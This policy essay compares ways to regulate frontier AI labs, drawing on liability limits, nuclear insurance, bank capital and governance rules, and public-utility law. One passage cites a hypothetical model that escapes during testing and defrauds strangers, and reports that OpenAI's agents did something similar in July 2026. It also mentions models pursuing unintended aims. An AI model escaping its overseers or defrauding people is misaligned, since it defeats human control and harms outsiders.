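Ball, writing without Ramakrishnan, makes the most developed proposal for a trade. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits seeking damages for wrongful injury) over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models.

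The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, nor would it cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and defrauds strangers, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A certificate would not have protected OpenAI in that case. Legislators could also limit the protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

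Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. A careful lab would therefore avoid a certifier known for careless clients. But the commission might hesitate to carry out the threat, because doing so would punish careful labs for a rival's failure and could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

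Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to policing misuse of AI models. Nobody sues the telephone company when a criminal uses a phone to commit fraud. A model that can help with almost any intellectual task can also help with almost any crime, so a jury could call nearly every misuse foreseeable. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller one was more to blame. Lawsuits are also expensive. Only about half the money paid out reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

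An AI developer can try to train its model to refuse a request for help with a bioweapon, which a phone company cannot do with its network, and this weakens the telephone comparison. The vaccine figure also supports a different policy from Ball's. The vaccine program limits lawsuits but pays the injured from a fund, whereas Ball's proposal offers no fund to people harmed by misuse. If the misuser had no money and the developer was careless but not grossly negligent, the victim might get nothing.

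The price is also hard to set. Suppose certification costs a lab $50 million a year. If the lab expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it only $20 million a year, it will stay out. If it expects them to cost $200 million, it will join, but then the public gives up lawsuits that already gave the lab a strong reason to be careful. The trade makes the public safer only if the auditors prevent more harm than those lawsuits would have. They might, since an auditor can act before anyone is hurt, but the law would remove the lawsuits even if the auditors failed.

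The scheme is voluntary, so it is not part of the mandate route. A lab that planned to rush could skip certification and risk being sued. The scheme would not change directors' duties either, although directors would take a certificate worth hundreds of millions of dollars seriously.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power combines protection from lawsuits with a compulsory license. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for an accident and made financial protection a condition of a reactor's license.

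The operator of a large reactor now buys about $500 million in private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In a severe accident, the companies also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Beyond that total, the companies owe nothing, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

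This is a better deal for victims than Ball's, because they get a large fund in exchange for the limit. It also gives each company a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up their own organization to inspect one another's plants. A shared fund might similarly lead AI labs to report a reckless rival.

About 90 reactors share the cost of nuclear accidents, but there are perhaps ten frontier developers. To provide $15 billion, ten developers would each have to promise $1.5 billion, or five would each have to promise $3 billion. Sharing the cost also brings back moral hazard. If ten labs contribute equally, the lab that causes an accident pays only a tenth of the shared bill and none of the damage above the limit. Nuclear regulators make up for this with strict licensing and constant inspection. An AI law that copied the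 liability limit without the inspections would mostly subsidize developers.

### Making labs hold capital

Another proposal would apply bank capital rules to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A lab would have to set aside money in proportion to how dangerous its models are. If the requirement were 2 percent of revenue for a limited, well-understood model and 30 percent for a powerful one that nobody could explain, a lab earning $10 billion from its models would set aside $200 million in the first case and $3 billion in the second. The lab would still own the money but could not spend it on computing. Investors would notice the difference, so safety research that moved a model into a lower category would pay for itself.

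The requirement is attractive because it imposes a cost on the lab before anything goes wrong, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward. In the example of the two labs, it works like a penalty for rushing. It also makes owners risk more of their own money, which is one way capital reduces moral hazard at banks.

A reserve requirement based on risk would be hard to set, because regulators have long records of how often mortgages default but no comparable record of how often powerful models turn against their developers. Labs would also have a strong incentive to train models to score well on whatever test set the requirement. Even banks, with all their data, can look adequate until the day they fail, as Republic First did. A large reserve requirement would also be easiest for the richest labs to meet. Charging labs more for a few things officials can observe, such as poor security or refusing outside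 testers, would be cruder but harder to game.

### Would a rescue guarantee make labs reckless?

A promise to rescue a failing AI developer would be the closest equivalent of deposit insurance. New Consensus argues that the government already makes such a promise implicitly to large corporations and financial institutions, citing the bank rescues of 2008 and 2023. It wants Congress to replace this with an explicit rule. If an AI company failed and its collapse would disrupt the economy, the government would turn it into a public research utility, paid for by a levy on the industry. It would pay for equipment and proven intellectual property but not for hopes of future growth.

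Wiping out speculative investors would remove much of their reason to gamble on a rescue. Others would still have less reason to be careful, such as business customers, who could depend on a shaky lab without a backup because they knew the service would continue. Healthy labs would pay for failed ones, so regulators would need to charge risky labs more, as the FDIC does with banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its shareholders lost their investment but its depositors did not, so "bailout" only partly describes what happened. GAO later put the insurance fund's net loss on the failures of that bank and Signature Bank at $3.2 billion.

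If investors expect the government to save a leading lab, the lab already enjoys a public benefit without paying for it, and that would be a good argument for imposing duties on it. But the plan responds to financial failure, and a lab can be both highly profitable and very dangerous. A rescue guarantee might increase the danger by letting the lab borrow cheaply to train its next model.

More fundamentally, deposit insurance prevents much of the harm it covers, because depositors who trust the guarantee don't run, and a bank that nobody runs on may never need the money. A promise to compensate the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack does nothing to stop the attackers. Money can replace a lost deposit, but no fund could restore the lives lost in an engineered epidemic, and a large enough disaster might leave nobody to pay claims or collect them. Insurance is useful for ordinary accidents,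 and perhaps for serious ones that cost billions, but the law has to prevent the worst harms.

### If the license offers only permission

Congress could impose duties and offer nothing in return except permission to operate. This would cost less and still give Congress a great deal of power over a profitable lab. In the two-lab example, the government could make restraint the better choice by paying each restrained lab 4 instead of charging each rushing lab 4. Against a restrained rival, a lab would then earn 9 from restraint and 8 from rushing. Against a rushing rival, it would earn 5 from restraint and 3 from rushing. But the public would pay the labs 8 in total every time the policy worked, whereas no lab pays the penalty when the penalty works.

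A compulsory license also covers companies that would refuse to accept oversight in exchange for a benefit, and these probably need restraint the most. A benefit is more useful as an addition to the license than as a substitute for it. For example, officials who hesitated to shut down a lab could instead suspend its protection from lawsuits for six months, making a breach of the license expensive without ending the business.

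The risk that a model will hurt people justifies requiring testing and security, and arguably holding directors responsible for harm to outsiders, but it is a poor reason to require cheap access for schools or a share of the profits. To impose duties like those, Congress would need to offer the company one of these benefits or show that people depend on its service so heavily that it should not set its own terms.

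## What do public utilities owe the public, and would those duties restrain an AI developer?

A public utility is a company that supplies an essential service, such as electricity or water, under special duties about whom it serves, what it charges and how reliably it delivers. These duties usually exist because customers depend on the service and have few alternatives. They can apply even if the company has done nothing wrong and received no favor from the government. English law long ago put similar duties on innkeepers and carriers, and the leading American case concerned grain warehouses.

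### From grain elevators to milk

In the 1870s, farmers in much of the Midwest had to send their grain to market through the elevators and warehouses of Chicago, where nine firms together fixed the price of storage. Illinois set a maximum price, and the owners argued that the state was taking their property. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed a phrase from a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" was no longer purely private. Waite reasoned that the owners had put their property to a use that affected the whole community, so they had to accept public control for as long as they continued that use. He thought it didn't matter that the business was new and had grown quickly, or that no earlier law was quite like this one.

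Justice Stephen Field replied in dissent that the public has an even greater interest in housing than in grain storage, so legislatures could now fix rents too. He thought almost any important business would qualify. The Supreme Court later moved toward his view. In 1927 it struck down New York's limit on the resale price of theater tickets and held that a business does not become public just because a legislature declares it to be.

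*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) ended that approach. New York had set a minimum store price of nine cents for a quart of milk, and it convicted a Rochester grocer named Nebbia for selling two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents. The Supreme Court agreed that the milk business was not a utility or a monopoly and held no special grant from the state. It still upheld the minimum price, five to four, because there was "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest". A legislature could regulate any business, including its prices, if it had a good reason and did not act arbitrarily.

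Congress could therefore put utility duties on AI developers without first proving that they had a monopoly or giving them anything in return. It would still need to show that the duties made sense.

New York set its minimum milk price partly for the sake of safety. A state committee had warned that farmers who earned too little for too long might relax their precautions against contamination. Many supporters of an AI license also want to limit competition partly for safety. But a minimum price would probably not have the same effect on AI labs, because they compete at least as much on what their models can do as on price.

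### What a utility has to do

Utilities have five main duties, all of which fall on the company and not on its directors. They must serve everyone who asks and can pay, and their rates must be just and reasonable. They may not discriminate between customers in similar positions, for example by selling one factory cheaper power than its competitor next door. They must supply the service reliably. Before building a major plant or line, they generally need a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which a government commission grants if it finds the public needs the project.

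The duties of utilities depend on one another. Ganesh Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023), a history of when utilities may refuse customers, explains that a company could evade a duty to serve by quoting an unwelcome customer an outrageous price, so courts also required reasonable prices. Later laws made companies post their prices and keep to them, and eventually commissions set the prices.

The certificate is the part of utility law most like a license. It prevents wasteful duplication, such as two sets of power lines along one street, but it can also protect established companies from competition. Oklahoma once required ice makers to get a license, which the state could refuse if existing plants already met local demand. When a man named Liebmann began building a plant without one, a licensed competitor sued to stop him, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Liebmann in 1932. Courts have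 been much more willing to uphold such laws since *Nebbia*, so the main protection against their misuse is now political.

### How the price formula rewards building

A commission traditionally starts by working out how much revenue a utility may collect in a year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (asset base × permitted return)

Suppose a commission regulated an AI developer that had operating costs of $2 billion, data centers and other assets worth $10 billion, and a permitted return of 9 percent on those assets. The developer could collect $2 billion plus $900 million, or $2.9 billion. If it expected to sell 29 billion units of its service, the commission would set the price at 10 cents a unit. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) write in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the usual aim of such regulation is to stop a company from cutting output and raising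 prices while leaving it a reasonable return on its investment.

Under this formula, a company earns nothing extra on its operating costs. If the developer spends another $100 million on salaries, it can collect only another $100 million. But if it builds another $1 billion data center, it can collect $90 million more every year on top of the center's running costs. If investors would accept a 7 percent return, $70 million of that would go to them and the remaining $20 million would be extra profit.

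The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility in this position uses more capital than it needs to produce its output efficiently. The Averch-Johnson effect disappears if the permitted return equals the cost of capital. But regulators can only estimate that cost, and they have reason to err on the high side because investors will not finance a utility that pays too little. Evidence on the size of the effect in practice is mixed.

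For AI, the effect would work against restraint, because computing power is a main ingredient of more capable models and a developer with spare data centers would be tempted to use them for training. The certificate requirement is one check, since a commission can refuse to approve a project. Customers might also have to pay for the excess data centers. *After the AI Crash*, a white paper listed on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, warns that current investment could end in an economic crash and leave data centers stranded. It suggests considering utility-style regulation, among other reforms, after a crash. If Congress used the traditional formula before then, developers would ask afterward to keep the unneeded buildings in their asset base.

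Regulators often guard against that by allowing a return only on assets that are "used and useful" to customers. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that stopped utilities from charging customers for canceled nuclear plants. Such rules protect customers but could penalize an AI developer for being careful. A lab that spent $1 billion training a model and then decided it was too dangerous to release might lose both the $1 billion and the $90 million annual return on it. Congress could avoid this by letting developers recover the cost of a model that officials agreed they should withhold.

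Everyday safety spending fares better under the formula. Salaries for testers and security staff count as operating costs, so a lab could pass them on to its customers and lose nothing by hiring more people, provided the commission accepted the expense as prudent. That works for an electric company because its customers cannot easily leave, but a commission that lets an AI developer raise its prices cannot make customers pay them.

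### Which part of AI would become a utility?

Sam Altman has said that he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" (quoted in Sitaraman 2026). Sitaraman's *AI as a Public Utility* explains that officials never had a strict checklist for deciding which businesses were public utilities. They compared new businesses with ones they already regulated, and at various times counted blacksmiths, slaughterhouses and insurers as utilities. These businesses usually supplied something that many other activities relied on, and they faced limited competition for reasons such as the cost of building a second network or the trouble of switching providers. AI fits the first description fairly well, but whether it fits the second depends on the part of the industry.

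Businesses build AI applications on models, which depend on chips and the cloud (data centers whose computing power AI companies own or rent). Narechania and Sitaraman would consider utility duties for chips, the cloud, and models, but not for applications. Chip companies might have to treat customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud companies would accept all customers at uniform, public prices. Model developers might have to give application makers equal access to their models and let them adapt those models into new products.

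The cloud is the most natural candidate. Narechania and Sitaraman compare it to electricity because it sells a standard product that customers can use for almost anything. In the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator treats the cloud as a more immediate economic problem than chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, and Ramzanali compares them to the railroads that once carried 90 percent of the country's coal. In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen argues that the enormous datasets developers use for training are becoming infrastructure too.

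Most of these writers worry mainly about economic power. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) opens instead by quoting OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. That risk is a good reason to control a model, but making it a utility is an odd way to do so, since a utility normally has to sell to everyone.

Senator Mark Warner deals with access and safety in separate bills. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) includes the AI AGENT Act, which would require certain large online platforms to give AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel) secure access. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, and the agents would have to act loyally toward their users. The duty to provide access would fall on the platforms, and nobody would gain a right to buy a developer's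 model. A companion bill would require frontier models to undergo tests led by the National Security Agency before deployment.

Separating the subjects avoids a direct conflict, since a developer would not have to sell a dangerous model to anyone. But the access bill would give AI agents more places to act, and an agent's loyalty to its user doesn't protect other people from that user. According to the office's summary, the tests would determine a model's risk, but the summary mentions no power to block a model that performs badly on them.

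### Is there a monopoly to regulate?

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed case against treating AI models as utilities. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. Frontier AI looks like one at first glance because training a leading model is very expensive and answering a question is cheap, much as laying track costs far more than running one more train.

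The cost of matching an AI model, by contrast, falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o in about half a year at a much lower cost. They imagine a railroad industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A competitor that arrived two years after the first company would pay an eighth as much.

They also doubt that the company with the most users will pull steadily ahead. Developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, so users' data seems less likely to give that company a lasting advantage than it once did. The products also differ, and some customers will pay for several.

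Goldstein and Salib would oppose utility regulation of price and quality even if a monopoly emerged. Under that kind of regulation, regulators would typically accept a single provider and specify what it must deliver. Leading experts disagree about how AI will progress, and Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out is to let many companies try different approaches.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that free models do not solve the problem, because most still run on the big companies' clouds. A cloud company can favor its own products or copy someone else's, as Amazon did when it launched a database service based on an open-source competitor. The law has never limited price controls to monopolies. *Nebbia* mentions an earlier case in which the Supreme Court upheld price controls on grain elevators in North Dakota, although about 600 of them stood along one railroad line and competition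 was strong.

Goldstein and Salib are persuasive about the price of models. A commission that took a year to set a price would often finish after customers had found something better or cheaper. Their argument is much less reassuring about safety, because the companies they describe have fast-moving rivals and, in one scenario, profit margins of about 1 percent. Such companies could hardly afford to hold back a model on their own. Greater competition therefore weakens the case for controlling prices and strengthens the case for binding every lab to the same safety rules.

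Traditional utility regulation offers a remedy for racing that is not among the five duties. Commissions often gave a single company the exclusive right to serve an area, so an electric company could delay a new plant for six months without losing its customers. An exclusive right to build frontier AI would end the race among American labs, but it would also give one company extraordinary power, sacrifice the variety that Goldstein and Salib value, and leave foreign labs free to continue.

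### When may a utility refuse?

*Deplatforming* shows that the duty to serve was never absolute, so it can be compatible with restraint. Innkeepers could turn away thieves, and telephone companies could cut off people who used the line to threaten others. Airlines must refuse passengers on the no-fly list. Banks must refuse money launderers, even though the harm falls on society and not on the bank's other customers. But a company may not exclude people merely because it dislikes them or wants to favor someone else.

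An AI developer with a similar duty could refuse to help someone make a weapon, and could probably require identification before selling access to a model's most dangerous abilities. A nondiscrimination duty would allow this because a hospital testing its own defenses and an anonymous stranger are not in similar positions. But the developer would need to publish its criteria. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, it posted no rule for how other customers could qualify.

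Companies can abuse these exceptions. AT&T used to disconnect customers who attached other companies' devices to their telephones, and said this protected the network. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1956, and the Federal Communications Commission rejected it again in 1968. An AI developer could likewise call a competitor's application unsafe, so a regulator would need enough technical skill to tell a real danger from an excuse. Companies can also refuse customers by mistake. Sitaraman describes how hard it is for people wrongly excluded by banks or airlines to regain access, which suggests that refused customers should have a right to an explanation and an appeal.

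A duty to serve could even help a licensing system if it applied to cloud companies. Congress could require them to serve every licensed developer on equal terms and forbid them to serve anyone training a frontier model without a license. Smaller licensed labs would get fair access to computing power, and officials would have another way to discover secret training runs. But cloud companies would have to know enough about their customers' work to recognize such a run, and a developer with its own data centers would escape the check.

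Refusing one customer is easier to reconcile with utility law than withholding a model from everyone. A developer could probably still keep an unreleased model to itself, because a company generally owes its duty for the service it offers to the public. But nondiscrimination rules can also require a company to treat outside businesses as well as its own. Under such a rule, a developer that used its best model for its own research and products while denying it to competitors would be favoring itself. The regulator could correct that by making the developer either release the model or stop using it internally. Stopping internal use would restrain the developer, but forcing a release could be disastrous, so an AI law would have to say which remedy applied.

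A duty to continue service could also make it harder to withdraw a model after its release. The owners in *Munn* could escape public control by giving up the business. Congress later removed that freedom in some industries, and a natural gas pipeline now needs federal permission to abandon its service. Under a similar rule, a developer that discovered a serious danger might have to wait for approval before switching off a model that hospitals relied on. The law could make an exception for emergencies. California's electric companies already cut power during dangerous winds so their lines do not start fires.

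| Duty | Effect on restraint | What an AI law would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate before building | Supports it, by stopping a project until officials approve | A test of danger as well as need |
| Service to all comers | Opposes it, by widening access | A right to refuse dangerous users and withhold unsafe models |
| Reliable supply | Opposes it when a model must be withdrawn | A power to shut down in an emergency |
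| Just and reasonable rates | Neither, unless profit depends on assets, which rewards building | Cost recovery for models withheld for safety |
| Nondiscrimination | Neither, since equal terms can be strict or lax | A rule for models used only inside the lab |

Of the five, the certificate is the most useful for restraining a developer because it puts the burden of proof on the company. Most proposals for an AI license would have officials decide whether a system is safe enough. A commission deciding on a certificate would also ask whether the public needs the system, and a developer might struggle to explain why people need a more capable model this year rather than in two years.

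Commissions usually judge need by demand, however, and demand for better AI is enormous. They mostly consider the needs of customers, but the victims of an engineered epidemic might never have used the model that helped cause it. Unless Congress told the commission to weigh the danger to those people, it would probably approve almost every new data center and training run.

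## Have regulators ever made directors answer to the public?

The duties of banks and utilities fall mostly on the company, but a few governments have also tried to change how boards work. American bank regulators proposed changes in 2023, California made them for electric companies in 2019, and Britain has made them for water companies and banks. A measure of this kind combines the two routes to restraint only if it covers every competitor, changes whom directors must serve, and lets someone enforce that duty for the public.

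### The FDIC's list of stakeholders

After three large banks failed in the spring of 2023, the FDIC's board voted three to two on October 3 to propose new standards for bank boards. The FDIC's *Guidelines Establishing Standards for Corporate Governance and Risk Management for Covered Institutions* (2023) would have applied to 57 state-chartered banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Each director would have had a duty to protect the bank's interests and confirm that it operated safely. The bank's board also "should consider the interests of all its stakeholders", which the FDIC said included shareholders, depositors, creditors, customers, regulators and the public.

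Most of the proposal was about how the board should organize itself. A majority of directors would have had to be independent of the bank and its main shareholders. An independent director would have led a risk committee, and the chief risk officer would have reported to that committee or to the full board. Eberley (2023), the FDIC's head of risk supervision, added in the memo *Notice of proposed rulemaking* that breaking a risk limit should have consequences even if the bank lost nothing. That would be a good rule for an AI lab, where most breaches of a safety procedure do no harm and so are easy to overlook.

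The FDIC relied on Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets it set operational and managerial standards for banks' safety and soundness. If a bank did not meet a standard, the FDIC could ask for a plan to meet it. If the bank did not produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the FDIC would have to order the bank to fix the problem and could limit its growth or raise its capital requirement.

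The FDIC reasoned that badly governed banks had been more likely to fail in 2008 and 2023, and that a failure hurts depositors, employees, customers and the public. This is a good reason for boards to control risk, but a weaker one for them to consider the public's interests, because a failure also wipes out shareholders, so directors who serve shareholders already want to avoid one. The evidence for reorganizing boards is also mixed. The Mercatus Center's *FDIC Proposed Guidelines on Standards of Corporate Governance and Risk Management* cites research suggesting that independent boards limit banks' risk-taking, and other research linking independence to worse company performance. It also criticizes the FDIC for not estimating the proposal's benefits.

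### Did the proposal contradict state law?

State regulators objected most strongly to the sentence about stakeholders, because state law has directors serve the corporation and its shareholders. In its comment letter on the *Guidelines*, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) accepts that directors may consider depositors or customers when they think this is good for the bank, but calls that "a matter of judgment, not a mandate". The CSBS feared that a mandate would weaken the business judgment rule, since someone could sue directors for giving too little weight to a listed group. Armstrong Teasdale's *FDIC Proposes New Bank Corporate Governance Standards* reports that Jonathan McKernan, one of the two FDIC directors who voted against the proposal, also warned of a conflict with bank directors' existing duties.

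The FDIC's list conflicted with the law in states that put shareholders first, and it might also have clashed with state laws that let or require directors to consider other groups. Davis Polk's *Corporate process supercharged* points out that the wording of those laws varies from state to state. Brandon Milhorn, the head of the CSBS, said in American Banker's *FDIC proposal sparks overreach debate between critics and supporters* that the interests on the list may conflict with one another, and that the FDIC did not explain how a director should choose between them. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD, 2024) worried that the proposal would set a precedent for other industries.

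The FDIC's defenders could reasonably answer that the proposal only told directors to "consider" these interests, and that the preceding sentence still told them to protect the bank. A board could discuss how a decision would affect the public, record the discussion and then do what was best for the bank, much as Delaware law already allows. Shayna Olesiuk of Better Markets, a group that favors stricter financial regulation, told American Banker that the proposal was an appropriate response to the damage from bad governance in 2008 and 2023.

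But if directors only had to talk about the public, as this answer implies, the sentence created little conflict with state law and little reason to expect them to behave differently. If they sometimes had to put the public ahead of the bank, the change was enormous, and a power to set "managerial" standards was a weak basis for it. The CSBS argued that courts would expect clear instructions from Congress before letting an agency change whom directors serve. That seems right, because the federal minimum standard of care in *Atherton* came from a statute. Congress could avoid the problem by putting the duty in an AI licensing law, though it would still have to tell directors how to weigh competing interests.

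The proposal also left out some competitors, namely national banks and the state banks that the Federal Reserve supervised. Their regulators had less detailed rules for boards. Davis Polk expected that many of the 57 banks might consider changing their charter or regulator to escape the proposal. Only the FDIC had clear power to enforce the standards, and the CSBS feared it would also use them to sue the directors of failed banks.

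The FDIC withdrew the proposal on March 3, 2025, six weeks after President Trump took office. Travis Hill, who had also voted against it, had become acting chairman by then. The FDIC's announcement (2025) described the standards as "overly prescriptive and process-oriented" and did not mention stakeholders. Because the standards never took effect, nobody knows how bank directors would have responded to them.

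### California's wildfire certificate

In California, an electric company whose equipment starts a fire can owe billions of dollars even if it was not careless. It may pass the cost on to customers if the state's utility commission finds that it acted reasonably. In January 2019 the state's largest electric company, PG&E, filed for bankruptcy after a series of fires, one of which killed 85 people. That July the state passed AB 1054, which created a fund to pay for damage from future fires and offered better terms to companies that earned a safety certificate.

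Energy Safety, the state office that issues the certificates, explains these terms in its *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*. The commission presumes that a certified company acted reasonably unless someone demonstrates otherwise. If the company acted unreasonably, the certificate may also limit how much it must repay the fund. For example, if a company carelessly starts a fire that costs the fund $5 billion and the limit is $2 billion, the certificate saves its shareholders $3 billion.

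The statute does set conditions on the board and on executives' pay. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 8389*, a company must have a board safety committee of directors with relevant safety experience, and must report to the state on safety at board level. Each quarter it must disclose the committee's recommendations and summarize what it did about earlier ones. Its executive bonus plan must make safety a priority and use measurable targets. The law allows, but does not require, the plan to tie an executive's entire bonus to safety and to cancel it if the company causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that the law already required the board committee and an approved bonus plan before the legislature amended it in 2025.

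Energy Safety (2023) approves the structure of executives' pay but not the amounts. It has approved structures for the three largest private electric companies and the small Bear Valley Electric Service, which suggests that the better terms are enough to persuade nearly every company to get a voluntary certificate. But these companies have regional monopolies, whereas some AI labs might go without the certificate because they could lose customers to a less careful rival.

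None of these conditions changes whom the directors serve. The bonus plan must promote the company's financial stability as well as public safety. For new contracts, the law also calls for a significant part of executives' pay to depend on the company's long-term performance, and lets companies pay that part in stock that executives cannot sell for at least three years. This discourages executives from taking risks for a quick profit, but it also aligns their financial interests more closely with those of shareholders.

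The certificate is also hard to lose. It lasts 12 months, but if a renewal is pending, it stays valid until the state decides, and the law provides no way to revoke it. Energy Safety warns that a certificate shows only that a company has documented the required steps, not that it has done everything possible to prevent fires.

PG&E had a certificate when the state utility commission put it under closer oversight in April 2021. Less than 5 percent of the company's enhanced tree trimming in 2020 was on the 20 power lines it ranked as most dangerous. That July a tree fell on one of its lines and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles. Southern California Edison, which has said its equipment may have been involved, had received a new certificate less than a month earlier.

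These fires do not prove that the certificate failed. Drought and wind affect the number of fires far more than board committees do, and nobody knows how many fires there would have been without AB 1054. The tree-trimming case is better evidence. PG&E met the conditions for a certificate even though it knew which lines were most dangerous and worked mainly on others. An AI lab could similarly have a safety committee and an approved bonus plan while neglecting its most dangerous model. A better law would let officials suspend the certificate as soon as they discovered such neglect.

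### Public purpose at English water companies

In England and Wales, most water companies are private regional monopolies that operate under licenses. In July 2019 their economic regulator, Ofwat, made new objectives for boards compulsory. Each company had to establish a purpose, strategy and values, and its board had to be satisfied that these reflected the needs of everyone the company served (Ofwat, 2019). All 17 companies in the industry agreed to the change in their licenses.

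When Ofwat reviewed the companies' reports for 2019–20, every company had clearly stated a purpose, but Ofwat wanted to hear more about its effect and whether it had become part of the company's strategy and culture. An AI regulator would probably find the same, since the leading labs have published grand statements of purpose for years without anyone requiring them to.

Also in July 2019, Anglian Water went further by changing its articles of association, the British equivalent of a corporate charter. According to its *Articles of Association*, the company exists to do business "for the benefit of members as a whole while delivering long term value" for customers and communities and seeking good outcomes for the environment and society. "Members" means shareholders. British law normally requires directors to promote the company's success for shareholders' benefit, while considering employees,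 the community and the environment. If a company has purposes beyond benefiting shareholders, its directors must pursue those too. Anglian's clause therefore probably broadens its directors' duty, but it doesn't specify what they should do when shareholders and customers want different things.

Anglian's owners, a group of investment funds, supported the change. Undoing it takes a three-quarters majority of shareholders, and an article for the Aldersgate Group (2019) that explained Anglian's reasons predicted that investors interested only in profit would probably look elsewhere. That hope is sensible and might apply to AI as well, because investors who accept a purpose clause when they buy in will find it harder to object to later.

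But the clause did not settle what the public interest was. Within months Anglian was disputing Ofwat's limits on its spending and prices for the next five years. CorpComms Magazine's *Public interest journey* (2020) reported that Anglian had taken the dispute to the competition authority, arguing that the limits were bad for customers in the long run. The authority later allowed Anglian higher returns than Ofwat had. Anglian may have been right, since low spending can leave pipes to decay, but the higher returns also benefited its shareholders. An AI lab with a public purpose could just as sincerely argue that the public needs its next model soon.

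The clause also did not prevent regulatory action against Anglian. In July 2025 the company agreed to a £62.8 million package of penalties and spending after Ofwat found serious failings in how it ran its sewage system. This is only modest evidence against the clause, because some of the causes may have predated it and companies without such a clause did no better.

### Thames Water and the missing enforcer

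Britain's largest water company, Thames Water, has had the same license objectives for its board since 2019. Its debt had reached £19.81 billion by September 30, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan*, 2026). Its main lenders have offered to write off £6.4 billion, put in £3.5 billion of new equity and give the government a golden share (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). A golden share usually carries a special power, such as a veto over a sale. Thames's board backed the plan, but Ofwat had not decided on it as of December 2 (Wraight, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, 2026).

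Much of that debt dated from before 2019, so the objectives for boards did not cause Thames's problems, but they did not solve them either. A narrower license condition achieved more by requiring companies to take their performance for customers and the environment into account before paying dividends. In May 2025 Ofwat announced an £18.2 million penalty against Thames for payments that broke the rules. Officials could check a payment against a rule, which is much easier than deciding whether a board had the right values.

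In 2025 the government-appointed Independent Water Commission reviewed the whole system. By then other companies had adopted public-benefit clauses in their articles. The commission supported the clauses but noted that only a company and its members can enforce them, which excludes customers and people who swim near the sewage outlets. The commission therefore recommended that the regulator copy elements of the clauses into companies' licenses so that it could enforce them.

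Of these examples, this one comes closest to combining the two routes. A license condition would apply to every company, the clause would state a purpose beyond profit, and a public official could act if a company ignored it. But the commission wanted to do this "without displacing companies and directors' broader obligations", so the company would answer to the regulator for public benefit while its directors' duties stayed the same. The commission also admitted that a workable version might be hard to design, because officials would have to judge whether a company had served the public. It recommended pursuing the idea only if it proved practical.

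The campaign group Surfers Against Sewage wanted the commission to go further. Its *Water Commission Final Report Analysis* (2025) gave the commission its lowest rating, "Poor", on making companies operate for public benefit. The commission, however, compared companies in Britain and abroad and concluded that strong regulation mattered more than who owned them. It did not find that companies without shareholders, such as Welsh Water, reliably performed better. Changing an AI lab's purpose may likewise fail to make it safe without close oversight.

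### Putting a name on each responsibility

The commission also recommended rules for water executives similar to those for British bankers. A named person would be responsible for each of a few areas, such as finance, environmental standards and compliance with the license.

Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to show that any particular executive was to blame for a bank's failures. Since March 2016, a bank has needed regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a senior role, such as chief executive or head of risk. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up who was in charge of that area and fine or ban that person. To do so, regulators must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament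 had originally planned to make managers prove that they had, but it dropped the plan in 2016. In the worst cases, a manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the bank's main technology supplier was ready. The fine was small and came five years after the failure, but regulators could hold Abarca personally accountable because overseeing the supplier was his named responsibility.

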